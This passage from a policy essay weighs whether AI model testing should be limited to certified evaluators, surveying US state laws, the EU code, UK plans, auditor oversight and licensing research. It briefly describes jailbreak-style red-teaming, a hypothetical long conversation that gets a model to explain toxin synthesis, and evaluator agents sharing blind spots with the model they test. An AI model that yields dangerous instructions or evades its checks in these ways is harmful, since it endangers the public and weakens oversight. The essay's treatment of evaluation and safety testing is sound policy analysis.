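Virginia came closest to creating a conventional licence. As introduced in January 2026, HB 797 would have let verification organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Legislators replaced the scheme with a study, and the governor approved that version on 8 April (FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026)).

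The enacted text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission on technology and science to evaluate whether a framework for these organisations is feasible. The commission must consider the size of the risks, the cost to the state, what other states do, and whether measurable indicators of risk are available. It must examine licensing, and which agency could run it, only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

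It makes sense for a state to identify usable measurements before it licenses evaluators, because without them it will struggle to say what a licence holder should be able to do. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates Virginia's study by describing it as an instruction to recommend licensing legislation. It also says California created a licensing process, although California's laws provide for registration and voluntary designation. The coalition, an advocacy group, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

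### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The American laws mainly cover audits, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers evaluation itself. The code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for severe, large-scale risks, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

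To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, along with technical skill and experience in evaluating models. They also need adequate information security and must agree to protect confidential material. These requirements are the most specialised of the current tests of competence because they call for expertise in the particular risk, so a person qualified to test for cyberattacks would not automatically be qualified to test for biological weapons. But they don't distinguish between methods, so an expert on biological risk with experience of benchmarks might appear qualified to run a laboratory trial.

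The code does not require evaluators to hold a certificate, and developers initially decide whether an evaluator meets the criteria. The exception for developers who search and fail to find a qualified evaluator is understandable while the field is small, but it also gives a reluctant developer a reason to set its requirements so high that nobody meets them.

### Why the UK put individuals first

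The UK uses "AI assurance" for work that measures and communicates whether AI systems are trustworthy, including audits and evaluations. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted 524 companies in this market, with about 12,500 employees. It found that the quality of their services was unclear. Some AI assurance certificates existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

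The government considered three models it could support: certification or registration of individuals, a quality mark for particular processes such as bias audits, and accreditation of whole firms. It decided that individual credentials had the most potential in the near term and that the market was not mature enough for the other two.

The roadmap raises several objections to process marks. Assurance firms often tailor their work to each client and combine several processes, so a mark for one process might be a poor guide to the whole service. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites a security certification scheme for computer products that took six months to a year on average, longer than some AI models stay current. A mark might also suggest agreement on best practice where there is none. Accreditation of firms posed a similar problem, because their services vary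 too much for one set of requirements.

Individual credentials avoid some of these difficulties. A person's knowledge of statistics or law stays useful when a firm changes its methods, and a firm can hire certified staff without having its whole service approved. But the worry about false agreement also applies to individual credentials, because an examination needs accepted answers.

The government seems to have recognised this, since it did not immediately propose an examination. It thought that setting up a regulated professional body now might be premature, and it gave the preparatory work to a consortium of professional bodies and organisations involved in standards and accreditation. The consortium launched in June 2026. Its first-year tasks are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills and competencies framework, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from their clients.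 Certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditing as one specialism within a wider profession.

The skills framework will probably matter most, because it could serve the same purpose as the nuclear cardiology board's practice analysis. The roadmap's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, whose titles CHECK testers must hold, but the roadmap sets no similar requirement for an AI credential.

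"Registration" also means something different in the two countries. In the roadmap, people join a professional register after an industry authority has assessed their skills, knowledge and experience. An auditor in California registers by filing information and paying a fee. A company that advertises "registered AI auditors" could mean either.

### Who would inspect the auditors

Even a competent firm can do a poor audit, especially when the client is paying and wants a quick answer. The Transparency Coalition points out that accounting firms risk their reputations on the accounts they approve, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. But reputation is a limited safeguard, since the fear of losing it did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving those accounts.

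In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a body to oversee auditors of frontier AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002. Firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets must register with the board. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's finished audits, read the working papers and judge whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion.

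An AI inspector could do much of this job before evaluators agree on what every result means. The inspector could find faults such as tuning on the final questions by reading the working papers, without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

Unlike an examination, inspection would cover evaluators' ordinary work, as the reviews of CHECK reports do. California and Illinois already require some of the records that inspectors would need. California auditors must keep evidence for ten years, and Illinois auditors must record their methods and the information they reviewed. But California's system relies on complaints, and the Illinois audit provision does not require anyone to re-examine a sample of audits.

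Buyers also need to know how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI assurance levels". The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The levels apply to the audit, not to the person who conducts it. Even an excellent evaluator with a personal credential could support only a low level of assurance if given a week and restricted access.

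The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, proposed a clearinghouse in September 2026 for sharing evaluators' work. Buyers could see how different evaluators had approached the same risk, which could make weak testing easier to spot. The clearinghouse's value would depend heavily on what developers allowed evaluators to share.

In a June 2026 framework described in the California committee's analysis, Anthropic proposed requiring developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, then publish a review covering the quality of the report's reasoning, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed with the company's estimate of the risk. Anthropic would itself be subject to this rule, which large developers can afford more easily than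 small ones. Still, a published disagreement would give outsiders a way to judge both the evaluator and the developer.

In an essay published at the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. His proposal, like the EU code, divides testing by risk rather than by method.

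### Federal proposals

Congress has not decided who may evaluate AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists federal bills, executive actions and industry plans among the recent proposals for outside assessment.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which was law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. That could make private credentials less important for the most dangerous tests, because the government would choose and train its own evaluators.

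Illinois has planned for a federal law by letting developers follow federal rules in place of the state's, but only if state officials have designated those rules. Among other conditions, the federal rules must require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. Government evaluators working inside a company might not meet that condition.

The table compares the state laws, the EU code and the UK plan as they stood in early December 2026.

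| Rule | Status | Main date | Who or what it covers | Test of competence | Limit by method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California AB 1405** | Law; registration will be compulsory | 1 January 2029 | Audits of controls that companies need to comply with state law | None to register; each audit team must have the necessary skills | None |
| **California SB 813** | Law; designation is voluntary | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Organisations that assess AI risks | State agency will review qualifications, staff and methods | None in the Act |
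| **Illinois SB 315** | Law; annual audit will be compulsory | 1 January 2028 | Auditors of large frontier developers | "Demonstrated competence", with no approval in advance | None |
| **Virginia HB 797** | Law ordering a study | Report due by 1 November 2026 | A possible framework for verification organisations | None yet | None |
| **EU code of practice** | Voluntary code | July 2025 | Outside evaluators of the most capable models | Expertise in the risk, and experience of evaluating models | None; expertise must match the risk |
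| **UK roadmap** | Government plan | September 2025; consortium launched June 2026 | Individuals who work in AI assurance | None yet; skills framework planned | None yet; auditing may become the first specialism |

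## Whether only certified evaluators should be allowed to test

Anyone who wants to go further than these rules, and reserve testing for people with a certificate in a particular method, has to defend five premises:

- Poor evaluations do harm that clients and regulators cannot detect.
- Lack of individual skill is a main cause of poor evaluations.
- Examiners can test that skill one method at a time, although AI risks cut across methods.
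- Someone can enforce the limits on each certificate without the hospitals and insurers that do so in cardiology.
- The gain from better testing exceeds the loss from shutting out independent researchers, journalists and unconventional red-teamers.

A ban on uncertified testing needs all five. Weaker rules can do without some of them.

### Harm that nobody notices

In Fathom's interviews, the person who complained that buyers cannot tell good evaluators from bad ones sells evaluations, but a buyer has made a similar complaint. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Lama Ahmad, then OpenAI's red-teaming lead, pointed at a 2024 workshop to the lack of clear frameworks for deciding which outside evaluators to trust and in what areas.

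An evaluator's error does more harm when it makes a model look safer than it is, because the developer is less likely to catch it. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model can help someone make a weapon, the developer has a strong reason to check and will probably find the mistake. If the evaluator wrongly reports that the model cannot help, the developer has little reason to repeat the test, since it has the answer it wanted and a release date to meet.

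A sceptic could reply that evaluations have too little influence for bad ones to matter. The Belfer Center's November 2026 study *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings the study could track, and only one case led to binding action.

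The study cannot count fixes that companies made privately or without crediting the evaluator. It also covers alarming results, whereas a reassuring result can do damage without any response from the company, because the release goes ahead. Still, there seems to be no well-documented case in which a faulty outside evaluation led to a release that then caused serious harm. This absence is weak evidence against the premise, since hidden harm would leave few documented cases, but it means the premise rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. The premise is plausible for reassuring results and much less so for alarming ones.

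### Is skill the main problem?

An excellent evaluator can still produce a poor evaluation if the developer doesn't give her what she needs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides those needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. Most outside evaluators get "black-box" access, which means they can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot examine its internal workings. "White-box" access would let them examine those workings and also retrain the model to see whether hidden abilities emerge.

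These limits can produce the same false reassurance as poor elicitation. If a model refuses to answer questions about pathogens, an evaluator who can test it only with its safeguards on may be unable to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking the answer. She could find out in an afternoon with a version that does not refuse. Too little time can have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who discovers on the fourth day that the test environment is broken can report the fault but probably cannot rerun the test.

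Evaluators may also arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that began earlier in development, including one involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would benefit from that arrangement, but its point about timing holds regardless of who does the testing.

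OpenAI has started to try this, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Four months is still a large improvement on less than a week, and OpenAI did not require anyone to pass an examination to get it.

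Money is another rival explanation. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to depend on the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues point out that a rule against paying for favourable findings does not fully solve this, because an evaluator may still fear losing future work or access. In other industries, auditors treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies about 10% or 15% of their annual fees. With so few frontier developers, many specialist evaluators would struggle to stay below that. Some organisations avoid the problem by relying less on developers. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from the research group Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the group's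 existence.

Personal ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. It misses recent jobs and pending offers, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while evaluating the company, and METR could still correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman shows that the standard has gaps, but not that any of these ties changed a result.

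Some evaluations fail because of their design. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow in scope to have changed employers' behaviour much, and better-trained auditors would have had to work within the same scope.

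The 2024 joint exercise offers some evidence on the other side, because three institutes had the same access to one model and still got different scores. Good access evidently does not guarantee a good or comparable test, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) also discusses this problem. But these were experienced government teams whose members would probably have passed an examination, so the exercise is better evidence for shared procedures and careful records than for certificates.

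A certificate could also help evaluators stay independent. An evaluator under pressure to sign a weak report could say that she would lose her credential for signing it. This works only if the board disciplines evaluators who sign weak reports and the developer cannot easily find another certified evaluator who will sign.

Nobody appears to have measured how much each cause contributes. Researchers could measure this by giving several teams the same model with a planted weakness and varying the teams' training, access and time. Until someone runs that study, it is reasonable to believe that skill matters, but not that a lack of it is the main problem. If a rule only required evaluators to be certified, a developer could still buy a weak test from a well-qualified person.

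### Someone has to judge the whole

Examiners could already test candidates on parts of some methods, such as automated benchmarks and human-assistance trials. Combining the results is harder. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone release a pathogen. The model scores well on a benchmark of the relevant biology, a laboratory trial is inconclusive, and a red-teamer gets past the safeguards after 40 hours. Each specialist may have done good work within the scope of a certificate, but none has determined whether the model could help with a release.

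Specialists can also miss problems that span their areas. The red-teamer may assume somebody else has tested what the model does with outside tools, while the agent evaluator assumes the safeguards will block dangerous requests. Both reports could be accurate, and the developer could still miss an attack that uses a tool to get around a safeguard.

A physician with a certificate in nuclear cardiology normally also has a medical licence and training in cardiology as a whole, and the patient usually has a doctor who weighs the scan against everything else. AI evaluation has no comparable general profession to which a board could add narrow certificates.

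Brundage and colleagues' proposal would supply some of what is missing. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and a lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to use several organisations with different expertise and to let them say publicly where their conclusions differ. This would help a lead auditor, because a disagreement between specialists may reveal a gap neither would have found alone.

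However, a board would have great difficulty examining the lead auditor's main skill, which is judging whether mixed evidence justifies a release. It could check whether a candidate notices that nobody tested the tools, but not whether she is right about the release. So single-method certificates could identify competent contributors, but they would not certify the most consequential judgement.

### Who would enforce a certificate's limits

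In AI, the developer has the power most like a hospital's or Medicare's, since it controls access to unreleased models. Developers already set many of the terms. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Developers would be poor enforcers of a certification rule because they have an interest in the results. A company could turn away a critic because her certificate covers benchmarks and the project involves agents, then ignore the same limit for an evaluator it preferred. Once a company releases a model, it has less control over who tests it, because anyone with an account can do so. Nobody controls downloadable models the way the NRC controls radioactive tracers, so people can test them on their own computers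 without anyone else knowing.

The limits would be easier to enforce when someone relies on a result. A government department could refuse to count a laboratory trial unless the person who signed the report holds a certificate in that method, much as CHECK requires a team leader to be qualified in the type of system under test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits by accredited auditors before buying AI services for health care or defence.

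The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would work more like a hospital's privileging committee. It would accredit auditing firms, assign auditors to developers, and fund the system through industry fees. If it also matched each job to the auditor's specialty, it could limit what each auditor tests without relying on the company under test. The proposal exaggerates when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors they choose, since government institutes and academics also test models. But neutral assignment addresses who pays and selects the auditor as well as the auditor's skill, while a certificate addresses only skill.

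Enforcement is therefore possible for official or purchasing decisions. It would be impractical for everything else people do to test AI systems.

### What economists have found about licensing

A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, reviewed much of economists' research on what happens when governments restrict an occupation to qualified people. Stricter licensing came with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, and with better quality in only 2 of 12.

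Later studies compared American states that license an occupation with states that do not. *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Peter Blair and Bobby Chung, 2019) estimates that licensing reduces the supply of workers by 17% to 27%. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas, 2023) finds that licensing raises wages by about 15% and reduces employment by about 29%. Customers valued licensed workers more, but not enough to prevent a net loss, which the paper estimates at an average of 12% of the total benefit that workers and customers get from the occupation.

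Customers may not pay much attention to licences. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato et al., 2024) studied a website where people hire tradesmen to work on their homes. Customers responded strongly to prices and reviews, but hardly at all to whether the site had verified a tradesman's licence. In places with stricter licensing rules, prices were higher and customers were no more satisfied.

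These occupations differ from AI evaluation in how easily people notice bad work and whom it harms. A homeowner can usually see whether a new sink leaks, and most of the damage from bad plumbing falls on the person who hired the plumber. A poor evaluation of a dangerous model may go unnoticed and could hurt people who never heard of it. The best historical case for licensing also involves severe harm that customers could not easily judge in advance. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (D. Mark Anderson and colleagues, 2020) found that American laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced maternal deaths by about 7% in the early twentieth century. But by then doctors and midwives had some idea of good practice, such as keeping hands and instruments clean, whereas AI evaluators have less agreed practice for a licence to enforce.

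Weaker credentials seem to distort the market less. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Alan Krueger, 2013) found that licensed workers earned about 18% more than similar unlicensed workers, while government certification had a much smaller effect on pay. That fits the legal difference between the two, since people can do the work without certification but not without a required license.

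### Many amateurs against a few experts

Excluding outsiders probably does more harm in red-teaming than in most occupations, because variety among testers is valuable in itself. Suppose a model has one serious weakness. Twenty certified red-teamers each have a 10% chance of finding it, and 200 uncertified people each have a 2% chance. If they search independently, the certified group will miss the weakness about 12% of the time and the uncertified group about 2% of the time, even though each certified tester is five times as likely to find it.

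The comparison depends on the assumed odds. If each outsider had only a 0.5% chance of finding the weakness, the uncertified group would miss it 37% of the time. A large group would also be less useful than it looks if its members copied tricks from one another, because they would not be searching independently. Still, the two groups together will do at least as well as either alone unless outsiders take up so much of the experts' time that the experts find less. A rule that excludes outsiders has to improve the remaining testers enough to make up for what the excluded ones would have found, and nobody has shown that certification would do this.

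Journalists and academics also look for different things. A certified evaluator normally tests for risks named by the client or a syllabus, whereas a reporter may start from a reader's complaint about something neither had listed. In the United States, a law that stopped reporters from testing a public chatbot and publishing what they found would probably face a free-speech challenge. On present evidence, the expected gain from a general ban on uncertified testing does not justify the loss.

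### The dentists' board, and who could found one for AI

A licensing board can also use its power to protect its members' income. In North Carolina, dentists earned substantial fees from whitening teeth until other businesses began offering it for less. Six of the eight members of the state's dental board were practising dentists. After dentists complained, mostly about the low prices, the board sent at least 47 letters telling the businesses and their suppliers to stop, and many did.

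The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of breaking competition law, and the board replied that it was immune as a state agency. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board, six to three, in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*. The Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the same market.

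The ruling would matter to any state that let a board of practising evaluators decide who may test AI. The board might define "evaluation" broadly enough to cover a cheaper competitor or a troublesome academic, just as the dentists treated teeth whitening as dentistry. A purely private board would not have this immunity. It could generally offer a voluntary certificate without difficulty, but if the main developers agreed to give only certificate holders access, rejected evaluators might have grounds to sue.

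Each obvious founder of a certifying body has a conflict of interest. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites CNN's reporting that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. The talks followed a proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for a body similar to the one that regulates American stockbrokers. These companies have the expertise and the money, but they would be helping to decide who is fit to test their models.

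Evaluation organisations know the work better than anyone else outside the developers, but they would be setting the terms of entry for new competitors. People also move between evaluators and developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says that he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that developers' staff are well suited to evaluating models.

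A government could found the board itself, but it would still need to draw experts from the same small field. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could leave too few people to write the exam questions. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private companies may be unable to sell theirs quickly. They recommend that the body overseeing auditors have substantial representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries, varied funding, and a role for several governments in appointing and removing board members.

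The two main American heart societies let a guideline panellist with a relevant commercial tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects, according to Bak-Coleman. An AI board could similarly let people from developers and evaluation firms draft questions, while statisticians, public-interest groups and experts from neighbouring fields vote on the pass mark and the scope of the certificate. Those voters would sometimes have to settle technical disputes they do not fully understand, but that is probably a smaller problem than letting those already in the market decide who may enter it.

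The board should also limit job moves between evaluators and AI developers. According to the New York State Assembly, a New York bill would allow the office that accredits verifiers to bar their employees from working for frontier developers for a period after they leave. A long ban could discourage good people from becoming evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise for recent developer employees, who could do specific technical tasks in an audit but not lead it.

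### An uncertified outsider finds a serious flaw

Suppose a graduate student with an ordinary account and no red-teaming certificate discovers that a long, oddly worded conversation gets a public model to explain how to make a dangerous toxin. If only certified people may test, she had already broken the rule when she found the problem. She might keep quiet or post the conversation anonymously, and the developer could publicly dismiss her as unqualified.

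None of this affects whether she is right. Someone else can repeat the conversation to see whether the model gives the same answer, and a chemist can judge whether the instructions would work. Neither check depends on her training. A report that the model cannot explain how to make the toxin would depend much more on the evaluator's skill at elicitation. The case for a certificate is therefore much stronger when an evaluator reports that a model is safe than when the evaluator reports a flaw.

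Certification could still help after a tester finds a flaw, because a professional code might require her to warn the developer privately and give it time to respond before publishing. At a 2024 workshop, Google DeepMind researcher Nicholas Carlini said that penetration testers have rules about whom to tell and when, while his own practice with AI was to write a paper and post it online. It is often unclear whom to warn, because a flaw in one model can affect every company that has built a product on it.

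A clear route for reports would solve more of this problem than a certificate would. The student also needs legal protection. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, lists copyright and contract claims among the risks to outside researchers. Existing protections for security research may not cover tests for discrimination or harmful content, according to Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, who also spoke at the workshop.

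Brundage and colleagues propose protecting testers only if they report responsibly and don't misuse what they find. The student could meet those conditions because they concern conduct. If lawmakers protected only certified testers, they would come close to creating an exclusive right to test without saying so.

### One signature on an evaluation by AI agents

Suppose a certified evaluator asks a team of AI agents to test a model. The agents write the tasks, make 4,000 attempts, grade the answers and draft a report concluding that the model lacks a dangerous ability. She spends three hours reading the draft and signs it.

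Cardiologists already sign reports on images that sonographers made, but they look at the images themselves, and the laboratory has procedures for making them. The evaluator, by contrast, has looked mainly at the agents' description of their own work.

She could re-mark a random sample of 60 attempts. If she found no mistakes, she could be 95% confident that the agents had marked no more than about 5% of attempts wrongly. But a single successful attempt could overturn the report, and if the agents had marked it as a failure, her sample would have only a 1.5% chance of including it.

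Random checks are therefore not enough. She could also secretly add known successes to see whether the agents catch them, use a different model to search for near-misses, and read the most suspicious transcripts herself. She should also find out who made the agents. If they run on the model under test or a close relative, they may share its blind spots. A disclosure form that covers only the human staff's employers would not reveal this.

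Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem among human auditors, in which a lead auditor acts as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. An evaluator who must sign has a reason to be careful, but no more time to read 4,000 transcripts. The incentive may also weaken if she signs 40 such reports a week and nobody inspects them.

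Banning agents would be a mistake, since they can make more attempts than a human team and may notice things people overlook. A board could require the certified person to choose the target, inspect the test environment, plant the known successes and state how much of the evidence she read. Her examination would still provide little information about the agents. The archived test runs with planted faults that might be used to examine people could also be used to test the agents, but somebody would have to repeat that test whenever the agents changed. A useful credential would then apply partly to the set-up, as a laboratory's accreditation does, and only partly to the person.

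### Four strengths of rule

An exclusive right to test is only one way to use a certificate. The table compares it with three weaker rules.

| Rule | What uncertified people could still do | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusive right to test** | Use AI systems, but not evaluate them | All five |
| **Protected title** | Run and sell any test without using the title | Buyers cannot judge quality; skill makes some difference; examiners can test it by method |
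| **Certificate for official decisions** | Test and publish freely, but not sign the results that an agency requires | Poor results do hidden harm; skill is an important cause; examiners can test it by method; the agency can enforce scope; the gain exceeds the loss in those decisions |
| **Public register** | Test freely; anyone may join | Buyers lack information about evaluators |

Testing should not be restricted to certified evaluators. Nobody has shown that lack of skill is the main cause of poor evaluations, and a ban on uncertified testing would be impractical once a model is public. It would also probably exclude many outside testers and give the most power to whoever founded the certification board.

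A protected title would stop people from falsely calling themselves certified evaluators of, for example, human-assistance trials. Trademark law could already do some of this if a private board owned the title. Buyers could still hire someone without it, so a poor certification exam would do limited damage. The main danger is that buyers or a developer's lawyers would treat the title as proof of more than it covers.

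Requiring a certificate for official decisions is the most ambitious of these rules that could work soon, provided the requirement is narrow. An agency could accept evidence of danger from anyone, then have a qualified person check it. It would require a certified evaluator's signature only on results that suggest a system is safe, and only for methods with a credible examination. At present, those are little more than automated benchmarks and perhaps human-assistance trials. Exempting other methods would keep the rule from blocking useful new tests. The agency would also have to set minimum conditions for access, time and independence, or the signature would provide little assurance.

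A public register needs the least agreement. California's compulsory register will exclude auditors who fail to register, but a voluntary one would not have to exclude anyone. A register that listed only names and certificates would leave out most of the likely causes of a bad evaluation. For each finished evaluation, it could also record who chose and paid the evaluator, how many days the work took, what access the developer allowed, and how much of the testing was done by AI agents.
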